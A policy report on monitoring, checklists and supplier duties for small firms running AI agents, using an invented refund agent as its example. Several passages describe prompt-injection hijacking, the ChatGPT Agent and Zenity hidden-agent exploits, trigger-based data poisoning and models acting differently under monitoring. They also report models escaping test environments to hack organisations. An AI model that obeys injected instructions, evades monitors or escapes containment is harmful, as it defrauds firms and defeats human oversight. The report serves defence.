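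Counting refunds is also a limited defense. If refunds arrive independently at an average of 12 a night, an alarm set at 25 will go off by chance about once in four years. Real refunds come in clusters, for instance after a bad batch of kettles, so false alarms would be more common. A patient thief could steal $81,000 in 30 nights by taking three $900 refunds a night, without coming near the limit.

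The firm can catch that thief with a rule that raises an alarm if a payment exceeds the order value or goes to a new card. If the refund function already enforces these limits, the alarm should never sound. The rule is still worth having because it repeats every night the check that the employee made once in October, and an alarm would mean that the function had stopped working, perhaps after a careless update.

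### NIST's control overlays

The best-known federal checklist is NIST's Special Publication 800-53, a catalog of more than 1,000 security controls and enhancements. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, people adapting the catalog into a control overlay can choose controls, modify them, add guidance for a particular application, and fill in values the catalog leaves open.

The catalog leaves some important values open. One control requires an organization to review its audit records for unusual activity, but lets the organization decide how often to do so and what counts as unusual. The owner of the refund firm would not know how to decide either. An overlay for payment agents could set the frequency to "daily" and define unusual activity as "any refund above the order value or to a new card".

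As of October 2026, NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, offered no draft controls for AI agents. The page describes five "proposed use cases", including one for an agent working alone and one for several agents working together. NIST published a concept paper in August 2025 and an annotated outline for predictive AI, such as credit scoring, in January 2026. The page lists nothing newer except the project's change of name from COSAiS to COSIS on October 20, 2026.

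NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025), a set of slides, predicts that the controls for AI "will largely be similar to those required for any type of software". The agent overlays will therefore probably require limited access, logs, secure configuration and a plan for incidents, plus some additional controls for systems that act with little supervision. The refund firm's programmer can do most of these things.

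But the overlays will mainly suit organizations that already use the catalog. They will be optional, and NIST invites organizations to use as many or as few of the suggestions as apply to them. An experienced security manager will appreciate that freedom, but the refund firm needs to know which few suggestions to use.

NIST's wording of the checklist items will also matter. A busy owner can honestly answer yes to "Does the agent have only the access it needs?" and be wrong. The owner is less likely to be wrong about "Request a $900 refund on a $40 order. Did the function reject it? Date and initials." This test takes two minutes and needs no security training.

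### The difficulties of monitoring deployed AI

CAISI's main publication on monitoring is NIST AI 800-4, which NIST released on March 9, 2026. For this report, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, drew on three workshops in the spring of 2025, attended by more than 200 people, and on 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements by theme. They did not test any monitoring tools, so the report is good evidence of what practitioners find difficult and says little about what works. Academics were also the largest group at the biggest workshop: about 84 of its 157 attendees called themselves academic researchers, while about 42 said they deployed or distributed AI systems. (People could choose more than one role.)

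Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six categories. The last column applies them to the refund agent.

| Category | Question | What the refund firm could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Share of refunds that staff later correct |
| Operations | Is the service consistent? | Time until a customer gets a reply |
| Human factors | Is it clear and useful to people? | Customers who write again about the same complaint |
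| Security | Does it withstand attack and misuse? | Refund requests that the payment code rejects, by sender |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | Customer emails kept longer than the firm promised |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Very little, for a firm of ten |

Workshop participants' most basic complaint was that nobody had told them what to measure. There are few trusted standards, and the right measurements depend so much on the product that general tools help less than their buyers hope. Many participants also lacked reliable correct answers to compare the system's output with. The refund firm is better placed than most because its order records show what each refund should have been. But it has no such record for the agent's replies, so it would struggle to measure how often they mislead customers.

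Scattered logs are another common barrier. If the agent pays a thief, the hostile email is on the mail server, the model's request is in the firm's own records, the payment record is with the payment company, and the supplier may hold a copy of what the model received. Somebody has to match these four sets of records by time to reconstruct one theft. The firm could avoid most of this work with a small change made before any theft, which is to give each incoming email a number and attach that number to every later record the email leads to.

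Logs also create a privacy risk because they contain names, addresses and complaints. A program that scans outgoing replies for leaked addresses may store those addresses in a second place. Rao and colleagues describe a trade-off between privacy and detail, with no agreed way to settle it. The refund firm might keep order numbers and results for a year but delete the full text after 30 days. An investigator who arrives on day 40 would know that something happened but have trouble finding out how.

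Participants also said that customers may not pay extra for monitoring, and that organizations may avoid it because it is expensive. One warned that without qualified staff, monitoring can leave "blind spots and overconfidence". For a small firm, most of the expense would come from false alarms. Five a day, at ten minutes each, would take about 304 hours a year, or $18,250 at the $60 an hour assumed in the firm's testing budget. One a week would take less than nine hours a year. A small firm should start with a few alarms that almost never sound by mistake, and ignore products that promise to detect every anomaly.

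The report lists only one barrier specific to security, which is that some models behave differently when they detect monitoring. Large laboratories have good reason to worry about this, but the refund firm can largely avoid the problem by relying on the payment log.

Rao and colleagues also list questions on which practitioners have not agreed, including who should monitor and how often. "Does continuous really mean continuous?" one participant asked. For the refund agent, the answer depends on the damage. An hourly check of payments is probably enough, since the firm can stop further payments and sometimes recover the money. For a leaked address, an alarm one second after the email goes out is too late, so the firm has to stop the email before it is sent.

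### Security paperwork in federal agencies

The US government has tried both checklists and technical monitoring on its own computers for more than 20 years. The Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002 (FISMA) requires each agency to run a security program and undergo a yearly independent evaluation. Congress updated the law in 2014 and changed "Management" to "Modernization" in its name. In the early years, agencies showed compliance mostly by writing documents.

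John Streufert, then the State Department's chief information security officer, told Congress in 2010 that the department had spent $133 million over six years on 95,000 pages of documentation on roughly 150 major systems, or $1,400 a page. By then, the department had begun to scan its computers frequently and grade each office on the results. Within a year, the measured risk on its main unclassified network fell by about 90%.

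This is the best-known success story for continuous monitoring, but it deserves some suspicion because the score counted known weaknesses, such as missing software updates, and not break-ins. An office that receives a grade will work on whatever the grade measures, a worry that participants in CAISI's workshops also raised about AI. Still, attackers do exploit missing updates, and the 95,000 pages had not gotten those updates installed.

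Gaps in security paperwork can still be a warning sign. In November 2014, the inspector general of the Office of Personnel Management reported that 11 of the 21 systems due for a security authorization that year were running without a valid one. The next year, the office disclosed that intruders had stolen background-investigation records on 21.5 million people. The missing authorizations were a sign that the agency had lost control of its systems, though they did not let the intruders in. A checklist helps only if someone is required to act on the incomplete items.

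### FedRAMP's automated checks

FedRAMP is the federal program that authorizes cloud services for government agencies. Its older route took 12 to 18 months and relied on static documents, according to Amazon Web Services, which sells services that help companies through the newer one. FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, thought the older route's "continuous monitoring" amounted to little more than annual assessments with periodic check-ins, according to Secureframe, which sells compliance software. Buyers therefore have reason to ask what a supplier's "continuous monitoring" measures and how often.

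In 2025 the program began testing a replacement, FedRAMP 20x, which uses 63 "key security indicators" in 12 themes instead of hundreds of written descriptions, according to AWS's *Deep dive into FedRAMP 20x Key Security Indicators*. For example, a company that might once have written a page about how it prevents unauthorized access to its database could instead write a short program to check every day whether the database accepts connections from the open internet, and publish the results in a form that other programs can read. FedRAMP's *20x Key Security Indicators* (2025) argues that most of the assessment of a simple cloud service can be automated this way.

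| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | April to September 2025 | November 2025 to March 2026 |
| Security level | Low | Moderate |
| Who could apply | Any provider of cloud-native software | Phase 1 graduates, prioritized AI products and some critical services |
| Submissions | 26 | 14 |
| Progress | 13 reviews completed | No more than nine authorizations by April 27, 2026 |

FedRAMP (2025) said that the first phase included 26 services, more than its former authorization board had processed in its last four years. This comparison slightly favors the new method, because it sets services that entered the pilot against services that the board processed. FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* puts the number of completed reviews at 13 and attributes the shortfall to unexpected demand. Automation made it quicker to apply, but applications still had to wait for human reviewers.

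After the second phase, FedRAMP (2026) reported that the method had freed security teams from "checkbox compliance". Companies could build the automated checks into tools they already used. Reviews went faster when a company defined in advance what would count as a failure, and when the outside assessor had read the code behind each check. The assessors, however, were unsure how deeply to test. Red teamers complain about the same gap, and automation does not fill it. A program can confirm every hour that a refund cap exists without testing whether it can be exceeded.

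FedRAMP's experience is good evidence that automated assurance is feasible for cloud software. Its figures so far cover speed and participation, not whether services with automated checks suffer fewer break-ins. The companies that volunteered for a pilot were also probably better organized than most.

### Do basic lists prevent incidents?

The most relevant figure comes from Britain, where companies can earn a Cyber Essentials certificate by putting five basic controls in place: firewalls, secure settings, software updates, limits on user access, and malware protection. The British government says that organizations with these controls make 92% fewer cyber insurance claims.

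That is a very large difference, but some of it surely comes from the kind of company that seeks a certificate. An owner who applies for one is likely to be careful about passwords too. Because the certificates weren't assigned at random, the true effect could be much smaller. Even a third of the difference would be well worth the effort, though, since small firms can complete the basic version by answering a questionnaire.

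The American government also has a recent list, NSA's *Best Practices Guide for Cyber Hygiene* (2026). It sorts measures into tiers, from quick improvements, such as finding obvious gaps, to continuous monitoring. The NSA says that it validated the measures against attack plans generated by AI, which most checklist writers can't claim. But it wrote the guide for security teams in the military and its contractors, and it warns readers not to rely on the list alone. The refund firm could follow the same order by listing what it has, closing the obvious holes, and only then buying monitoring.

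Neither list is about AI agents, and no one seems to have published a comparison of agents with and without a basic set of controls. Ordinary lists probably work because most criminals look for easy targets and move on when they find an updated system. It is unknown whether people who attack agents do the same.

### The October 2026 practices on AI incidents

*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies disclosed in the summer of 2026 that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organizations. In response, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten incident practices in October, grouped into five stages.

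| Stage | What the agencies recommend | A version for the refund firm |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Technical controls; trained staff | Cap refunds; decide who may switch off the agent |
| Detect | Watch for unexpected activity; validate and secure the monitors | Set an alarm for odd payments; set it off on purpose once a month |
| Respond | Keep and analyze evidence; shut down undesired activity | Stop refunds; save the emails and the payment log |
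| Recover | Verify and strengthen containment before restarting | Rerun the hostile emails before turning refunds back on |
| Report | Coordinate with those affected; notify government; inform the public | Tell the shops, any shopper whose data leaked, and the model's supplier |

The document is mainly for developers and testers of highly capable agents, though NIST, NSA and CISA add that it may also apply to organizations that deploy such agents. In its press release, the NSA (2026) strongly encourages a broader group, "all organizations utilizing SI", to adopt the practices. The government's new term covers even a small business with a chatbot, which is unlikely to need some of the document's advice, such as how to stop agents from copying their own model weights.

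The definition of an incident would also confuse a small firm, because it can cover unauthorized payments but not those caused by prompt injection. If the refund firm discovers 40 strange refunds, it will not know at first whether a hidden instruction caused them, and it may take days to find out. Its immediate response should be the same either way. Guidance for small firms could drop the distinction and start from what the owner can see, which is money going to the wrong place.

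The advice to test the monitors carries over best. An alarm can fail without anyone noticing. For example, if someone renames a column in the payment log, the program may stop finding any refunds, including suspicious ones. To guard against this, an employee could place a test order once a month, issue a wrongful refund on it, and check whether the right person gets a message and reads it. The agent's password should not allow it to edit the log or turn off the alarm. *Train as you fight* (West and Gologorsky, 2026) makes a related argument for whole organizations, saying that government agencies should hold realistic exercises because checklists and response plans are not enough by themselves.

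Johnson highlights the agencies' caution about relying only on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. Chris Painter, the president of the testing organization METR, told Congress in October that large developers now rely almost entirely on such monitoring because their agents produce more data than people can read. A firm with a single narrow agent doesn't face that volume of data. It can use ordinary code to compare a refund with an order, and instructions hidden in an email can't manipulate that code as they might an AI monitor.

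A large laboratory's speed of response is harder for a small firm to copy. The laboratory can have someone on duty all night, while everyone at a ten-person firm is asleep. The small firm's alarm therefore has to trigger an automatic response. For example, the payment code could stop issuing refunds after the 25th refund of the night but let the agent keep answering questions. A few honest customers would have to wait until morning for their money, which seems a reasonable tradeoff.

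Much of the remaining guidance is unfinished. Parnes's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (2026) objects that the practices leave victims exposed. The agencies do recommend a channel for outsiders to report incidents, which the refund firm could provide by printing a complaints address that its agent does not monitor. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report on a May meeting of more than 400 people and leaves for future work how to divide responsibility among model developers, deployers and users. Until that is settled, a firm whose agent misbehaves may spend the first day disputing responsibility with its supplier.

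### When the government is the customer

Federal agencies can also require assurance as a condition of buying. In July 2024, MITRE, a nonprofit that runs federal research centers, addressed a memo titled *AI Red Teaming: Advancing Safe and Secure AI Systems* to the winner of that year's presidential election. MITRE proposed that independent parties red-team every high-risk AI system before an executive agency buys it and again while the agency uses it. It also called for binding standards for relevant contractors and, where appropriate, public release of test reports.

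In the memo, MITRE sensibly writes that red teaming never makes a system simply safe, only "safer" in the areas the testers examined. It therefore recommends testing for as long as an agency uses the system, which goes well beyond a one-time certificate. But a footnote sets aside the question of funding, which is the main one for small vendors.

Suppose the refund firm adapts its agent to refund campsite bookings, and a federal agency offers it a contract worth $40,000 a year. A $25,000 red-teaming test would take most of the first year's revenue, and the firm might need another if it changed models. A company with 50 federal contracts could spread the cost of one test across them. The agency could remove much of the smaller firm's disadvantage by paying for the test itself and sharing the results with other agencies that want the same product.

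MITRE's mandate might not apply to the campsite agent. The memo ties high risk to the federal rules of the time, which covered systems that affect people's rights or safety, and a $40 refund would probably not qualify.

The government has not adopted the mandate. In April 2025, the White House budget office replaced those rules with memo M-25-21, which tells agencies to test "high-impact" systems before use and monitor them afterwards but does not require an independent red team. A companion memo on purchasing advises agencies to secure the right to keep testing and monitoring what they buy. These duties fall on the agencies, but an agency that has to monitor a system will write monitoring into the contract, and the vendor will have to supply the logs.

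A cloud product may also need FedRAMP approval. The first 20x pilot was relatively accessible to small companies because FedRAMP let any provider of cloud-native software apply without an agency sponsor, and newcomers often have no federal customer who could sponsor them. Applicants still needed an outside assessor and an engineer who could write the automated checks. A firm that already manages its cloud settings through code could write these checks fairly easily, but one that sets everything by hand would first have to rebuild part of its operation.

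Procurement rules apply only to companies that want to sell to the government, and the refund firm, which works with online shops, does not. The rules can still affect such firms, because a large retailer may copy the government's questions into its own contracts. Many small suppliers could comply with a demand to see last night's test results, but a demand for 95,000 pages would hurt them.

### A short list with alarms attached

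Bank regulators already combine the two approaches. The OCC (2026), the federal agency that supervises national banks, has a framework for examining how banks use AI, including in customer service. It covers performance monitoring, testing, documentation and the risks of outside vendors, and it includes example controls and a method for sorting agents into tiers by risk. A small vendor that sells an agent to a bank will probably have to answer a long questionnaire based on this framework. With the tiers, it could have fewer questions to answer if its agent can do little harm.

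The refund firm could manage with a much shorter checklist that has an automated test for each item where possible.

| Item on the list | Automatic check | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds go only to the original card, up to the order value | Each night, a program requests $900 on a $40 test order and expects a rejection | Refunds stop |
| Each lookup covers one customer | The program asks for a second test customer's record and expects nothing | The agent goes offline |
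| Replies contain no other customer's address | A filter blocks any reply containing the address of an invented customer | The agent goes offline |
| Somebody can switch off the agent | None; an employee tries it every quarter | The programmer repairs the switch that day |

The invented customer in the third row is a marker for detecting data theft. No legitimate reply would contain that customer's address, so the filter should almost never block one by mistake. The filter will miss a thief who asks for one real customer by name, but it has a good chance of catching one who copies the whole database.

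If the programmer needs 20 hours to build this, the alarms sound once a week, and the monthly drill takes half an hour, the first year would cost about $2,080 at $60 an hour, roughly a third of the cost of one full round of testing in the earlier budget. These figures are invented, but the proportions seem reasonable because the checks are simple and only the drill, the quarterly test and the occasional alarm need a person.

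Checks like these can detect only failures that the firm has thought of. Red teaming can find others, and the firm can add each finding to the table as a new row. If a tester persuades the agent to promise a free kettle, for example, the firm can check later replies for similar promises.

NIST could do most of the preparation once for everyone. When it writes the overlay for single agents, it could add a two-page version for firms unfamiliar with the catalog, with perhaps ten controls and a few lines of sample code to check each one. The test kits for customer service agents could include the same code. A firm would then show its insurer a log of nightly results, and the insurer could see whether and when the checks had stopped running.

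## What the suppliers of foundation models can do for firms that build on them

The refund firm's nightly checks cover its own code but not the model it rents. Only the supplier can change that model, and the same supplier may serve thousands of other small firms. The main argument for focusing on suppliers instead of subsidizing their customers is that a few companies have the staff and access to fix a fault once for every firm that uses the model.

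Suppose, as an invented example, that a weakness in one model affects 5,000 products, each from a different firm. If each firm spends eight hours on a workaround at $60 an hour, together they pay $2.4 million, and any firm that never hears of the weakness stays exposed. If the supplier repairs the model instead and needs 2,000 hours at $150 an hour, it pays $300,000, and the repair reaches every firm, including careless ones.

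Suppliers can also fix reported flaws quickly. CAISI's staff got past the protections of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, by combining ordinary software flaws with an agent hijacking attack. They used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the flaws, and the method worked about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day. The security company Zenity later found an attack that left behind a hidden agent controlled by the attacker. The agent followed instructions in emails with subject lines starting with "TASK" and emailed back the results. According to SecurityWeek, Zenity disclosed the flaw on June 4, 2026, and OpenAI fixed it on June 8.

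In both cases OpenAI blocked one way of attacking a product it runs itself, but it did not fix the underlying weakness, which is that models sometimes follow instructions from untrusted sources.

### Limits of defenses inside the model

*Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), the AI search company Perplexity's reply to CAISI's consultation, explains why that weakness is so hard to fix. Programmers protect ordinary web applications by keeping instructions separate from data. When a customer types a name into a form, a well-built application passes it to the database only as data, so the database never runs it as a command. A language model receives instructions and data in one stream, and its own output can become a further instruction to it, so nobody can list in advance everything that might steer it.

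OpenAI describes prompt injection as an open challenge for agents like its ChatGPT Atlas browser, and Anthropic (2026) told CAISI that no model will ever withstand every hostile input. Anthropic therefore combines several defenses. It trains the model to resist such inputs, uses classifiers to check the model's input, output and internal activity for attacks, and has its products ask the user's permission for some actions. A firm that uses only the model, not Anthropic's products, has to build the permission step itself.

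Better models still help a good deal. To see how a better model compares with a limit in the firm's own code, suppose the refund agent receives 1,000 hostile emails in a year.

| Total loss | Emails succeed 5% of the time | Emails succeed 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Any amount to any card ($900 a time) | $45,000 | $9,000 |
| Original card only, up to the $40 order | $2,000 | $400 |

A fivefold improvement in the model saves $36,000, and the cap saves $43,000. The cap probably saves more than the table shows, since a thief would need a real order for each attempt. But the firm can't write a similar rule for everything. A few lines of code can't check whether a reply promises a customer too much, so the firm depends heavily on its supplier for that.

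### A fixed rule outside the model

Perplexity's paper arranges defenses in three layers. The first is screening what the model reads and training it to resist attacks, the second is running it in a sandbox, and the third is "deterministic policy enforcement for high-consequence actions". The Frontier Model Forum also wants fixed controls alongside defenses that use a model's judgment. The argument for at least one fixed rule is that the other defenses only make each attempt less likely to succeed, whereas a correctly written rule rejects an attempt no matter how many times it is repeated.

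Fixed rules become more useful as a system gains more agents. Suppose the refund firm splits its agent in two, so that one reads email and the other makes payments. An attacker fools the email agent into telling the payment agent that a manager has approved a $900 payment. Anthropic warns that an agent is likely to trust such a message more than text from outside. Perplexity calls this a "confused deputy" problem, after an old security term for a privileged program tricked into acting for someone with less privilege. A cap in the payment function still limits the payment, however many agents passed the message along.

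A rule can check only facts that the code has, so it will let through a $40 refund to a customer who is lying about a broken kettle. It will also block some honest requests, such as a refund to a customer whose card has expired. If it wrongly blocks 2% of 400 refunds a month, a person has to handle eight of them, which seems manageable. If it blocked a fifth of all refunds, the firm would be tempted to switch it off.

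### Who is responsible for what

Anthropic's reply to CAISI divides an agent into four layers. The third column applies its division to the refund firm.

| Layer | In the refund agent | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The rented model | The supplier |
| Tools | Order lookup, refunds, email | The firm |
| Harness, the program that runs the model step by step | The firm's code, perhaps built from a supplier's kit | The firm, sometimes with the supplier |
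| Environment | Servers, passwords, network limits | The firm and its hosting company |

According to Anthropic, most security testing focuses on the model, but the harm caused by a model failure depends on the harness and the environment. An injection that might do nothing in a closed sandbox could be disastrous if the agent can reach stored passwords. Anthropic says model developers should make models resist attack, while firms that deploy agents should restrict access, isolate the agent, check its inputs and outputs, watch for odd behavior and keep logs.

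The view that the risk lies mainly in deployment suits Anthropic, because it leaves most of the work to its customers, but it is also mostly right. The Center for a New American Security, which doesn't sell models, places the risk there too. And when IBM testers took over a coding agent's container, they did it through a badly chosen list of permitted commands.

Anthropic's advice for NIST is less convincing. It wants NIST to concentrate on measuring models, and to set standards for products only if NIST can keep up with them and explain what the standards would add. Anthropic's models did best in the Gray Swan competition, so it would gain from published measurements. The refund firm controls most of the other three layers but has nobody who knows how to secure them. A limit on refunds does not have to change with the product, although Anthropic is right that products change quickly.

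Some controls also require action by both the supplier and the builder. The Model Context Protocol, an open standard Anthropic developed for connecting models to tools, lets a builder label a tool as destructive or irreversible. This works only if the builder adds the label and the supplier has trained the model to respond to it.

Models that ask questions raise a similar difficulty. Anthropic found that Claude asks for clarification on 16.4% of turns in the most complex tasks, more than twice its rate on the simplest. This is sensible when a programmer is there to answer. But when the refund agent runs unattended overnight, it can only ask the person who sent the email, who may be the attacker. The firm has to route such questions to its own staff, because the supplier cannot know who would otherwise answer them.

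Third-party tools also fit the division badly. The company that runs a remotely hosted tool can change what the tool does after the refund firm has approved it, and the tool's output goes straight into the text the model reads. Anthropic keeps a reviewed directory of such connections and advises users to try any others in a sandbox first. This kind of vetting is one of the more useful services a supplier can offer a small firm.

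### Further training and silent updates

A supplier's test results describe the model as the supplier tested it. Some suppliers let customers fine-tune a hosted model, which means training it further on their own examples, and anyone with enough computing power can fine-tune a downloaded model.

The refund firm might fine-tune its model on 3,000 old emails and the shop staff's replies. In most cases, the staff did what the customer asked. Training on these examples could make the model sound more like the shop, but it could also make the model more likely to comply with any request in an email, since few of the examples show a refusal.

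There is evidence of this sort of damage, but it concerns misuse, not hijacking. Qi and co-authors reported in 2023 that training OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, made it answer nearly any harmful request. Harmless training data also weakened its safeguards, but by less. That model is old, and suppliers may now screen customers' training data better. The finding about harmless data matters more here because the refund firm would have no bad intentions for a supplier to detect.

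An outsider could also interfere with the training. The Frontier Model Forum warns that tampered data can plant a behavior that appears only when an otherwise ordinary input contains a trigger. The refund firm's data would come from an inbox that anyone can write to, so an attacker might send dozens of believable complaints that all contain the same odd phrase. If staff settled them generously, the model could learn to connect the phrase with generosity. A firm that only wants the agent to know the shop's rules should put them in the standing instructions instead of training the model. If it does train the model, it should test it with its hostile emails before and after.

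A supplier's update can make a firm's product easier to attack even when the firm changes nothing. Suppose a new version cuts the average attack success rate across 40 scenarios from 5% to 2%, but raises it from zero to 10% in the one that resembles the refund agent. The supplier could honestly announce an improvement even though the refund agent had probably become less secure. Some suppliers let customers stay on a specific dated version for a while, which helps, but a supplier can still change the filters around a hosted model without changing the model's name or version.

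### Hosted and downloadable models

| | Hosted model | Downloadable model |
|---|---|---|
| New weakness | The supplier can repair it for every customer | Each firm has to install a new version, if one appears |
| Old test results | May lapse after an unannounced update | Hold until the firm changes something |
| Filters against attacks | The supplier may include them | The firm adds its own |
| Losing access | The supplier or the government can cut it off | Nobody can recall the firm's copy |
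| Customers' data | Passes through the supplier | Can stay on the firm's machines |

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, notes that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. This helps a firm that tests carefully, because the model it runs stays the same as the one it tested. But Perplexity points out that running an agent on one's own machines reduces its exposure to the network while increasing the risk from insiders and configuration mistakes. A ten-person firm with no security specialist is likely to make configuration mistakes.

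The strongest recent figures against open models come from Scale AI, a company that red-teams models for large laboratories, businesses and government. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes a test that the company ran in September and published on November 24. People wrote 1,849 prompts covering eight kinds of attacker skill, such as reconnaissance and data theft, and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. Scale AI gave the prompts to six models, each as a single message with no follow-up. An AI judge counted an answer as a violation if it was meant for attack and specific enough to act on.

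The leading open-weight model produced violations on 44% of the prompts (roughly 814). Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the two best stayed under 1% (at most 18 prompts). The gap is too large to be noise, but six models are too few to conclude much about open models in general. A single message is also a mild test, and Oathout and colleagues themselves recommend testing a model as a coding agent that writes and runs code, with human experts judging the result.

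The larger problem for the refund firm is that the test measures misuse, in which the user is the attacker and the model fails by helping. The user of a hijacked agent is innocent. A model could refuse every request for ransomware and still pay $900 to the wrong card, because issuing a refund doesn't look like a crime. A model that refused all questions about security would score a perfect 0% on violations and might be just as easy to hijack as before.

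Open-weight models have also done badly in hijacking tests, so resistance to misuse and resistance to hijacking may well go together, perhaps because developers who spend money on one also spend it on the other. A firm that cares about hijacking should still look at hijacking scores. The misuse figure matters more to the public and to the two-person security company that the refund firm might hire. That company needs a model that will explain how a port scanner finds open doors on a network, and Oathout and colleagues rightly count refusing such a request as a failure too.

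### What Executive Order 14409 covers

Federal work with suppliers now runs largely through Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. The order gave agencies 60 days to take two actions on the most capable models.

The first was a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber abilities. The NSA director decides which models pass the threshold and become "covered frontier models". The second was a voluntary framework under which developers could ask whether a model is covered and give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The government and developers would choose those partners together. The order says that nothing in this part authorizes a mandatory license for releasing a model.

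So the tests measure what a model could do to other people's computers, but the refund firm needs to know how easily other people can hijack the model. The firm is also unlikely to be a trusted partner, because early access under the order is meant to strengthen critical infrastructure. The order lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among those that should get help with security tools. A clearinghouse for finding and patching software flaws could protect the refund firm indirectly, if one of the flaws is in software the firm uses.

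Even the small organizations the order targets may struggle to benefit. A memo in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* objects that the order sets no criteria for trusted partners, so access may go to companies that already have connections. It cites an earlier CISA partnership that never published clear criteria for joining and drew its first members largely from the biggest cloud and security companies. The memo recommends that NIST publish criteria based on what an organization does. It also recommends that federally funded research centers check models against the classified benchmarks, because the NSA currently both helps set the test and decides who has passed.

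The memo suggests budgeting $30 million to $75 million for the first year of those checks, at least three times CAISI's funding ceiling for fiscal 2026. That might be reasonable for national security, but it would be a poor-value way to help small developers because the results would stay classified.

The framework is also secret. The White House finalized it in August but had not released it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In November, the administration declined to give key documents about it to the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for them and reached an agreement in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that outsiders do not know which models the framework covers or who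 may read it.

Think tanks on both sides of American politics have criticized the framework. The left-leaning Center for American Progress calls it voluntary "in name only" in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Londoño (2026), at the libertarian Cato Institute, objects to its secrecy in *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*. The Congressional Research Service raises the opposite concern, that developers may decline to take part in a voluntary scheme or that 30 days may be too short to find the risks.

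It also mentions that the administration separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities. A small firm whose product relied on a suspended model would have to switch to another quickly, and its old test results would not apply to the new model. Keeping a second model tested and ready would cost the refund firm about $625 more per round of attacks, under the assumptions in its testing budget.

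### Testing agreements and unpublished results

CAISI has voluntary agreements with five developers. It announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*).

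The May agreements let CAISI test models before and after release. Developers may supply versions with some or all safeguards removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. This makes sense if the aim is to learn the most harm a criminal could do with a model. But a score for a model without its safeguards is little help in judging the version that the refund firm rents.

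The agreements leave out the makers of many downloadable models, but CAISI can download and test those models without one. The Congressional Research Service notes that the earlier versions of the agreements did not provide for publishing results. CAISI published some evaluations anyway, including research on security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

That changed in June 2026. On June 9, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the administration carried out the executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the story. A month earlier, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the Commerce Department had removed web text about the new testing agreements without explaining why.

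The pause has continued. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November 8, says the center has stopped publishing its research and has no permanent leader. Two former officials told the reporter that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The center has still put its name to guidance, such as the October practices on AI incidents, so the pause in publishing seems to apply to its evaluations of particular models.

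Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked the White House on June 30 to let CAISI publish again where possible. In his letter (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026), he argues that the DeepSeek findings helped businesses avoid unsafe models. The refund firm is in a similar position, since which model to use is the only decision about the model that it fully controls.

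Unpublished results can still help small firms. When CAISI privately told OpenAI about the flaws in ChatGPT Agent, every user got the fix without reading anything. The same could happen whenever the supplier of a hosted model receives a finding and acts on it. But a private finding can't help a firm choose between two models, and outsiders can't tell whether the supplier fixed or ignored the flaw. Private findings are also of little use to firms that have already downloaded a model, because they won't know they need a new version.

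There are good reasons to keep some results secret. For example, a detailed account of how a model breaks into power stations would help attackers do the same. The case for secrecy is much weaker for hijacking scores. A result such as "Attackers succeeded in 9% of scenarios within 15 attempts" doesn't reveal how to carry out an attack. Criminals may use it to choose which model to target, but they can learn that themselves by sending a few hundred emails. CAISI could keep its classified work on cyber abilities separate from its hijacking tests and publish the hijacking scores.

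### Ways to influence suppliers

The easiest first step for suppliers would be to publish security scores. Anthropic, itself a supplier, argues that the field has no agreed way to measure agents' security, and that a common one would encourage suppliers to compete. With each score, suppliers should report the date, the version, the number of attempts, whether the attackers could adapt, and whether the supplier's filters were on. They should also report how many legitimate tasks the model completed under the same settings, so that a supplier gains nothing by making its model refuse more.

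Advance notice of model changes would help firms that already test. Without it, the refund firm might rerun its attacks every week, which at $625 a run would cost $32,500 a year. If its supplier announced eight changes a year, the firm could test after each one for $5,000. Suppliers would have to keep the old version running alongside the new one for some weeks, which takes computing power. They would also need an exception for urgent repairs, because 30 days' warning of a security fix gives attackers 30 days to exploit the flaw. In those cases, the supplier could make the change at once and tell customers the same day.

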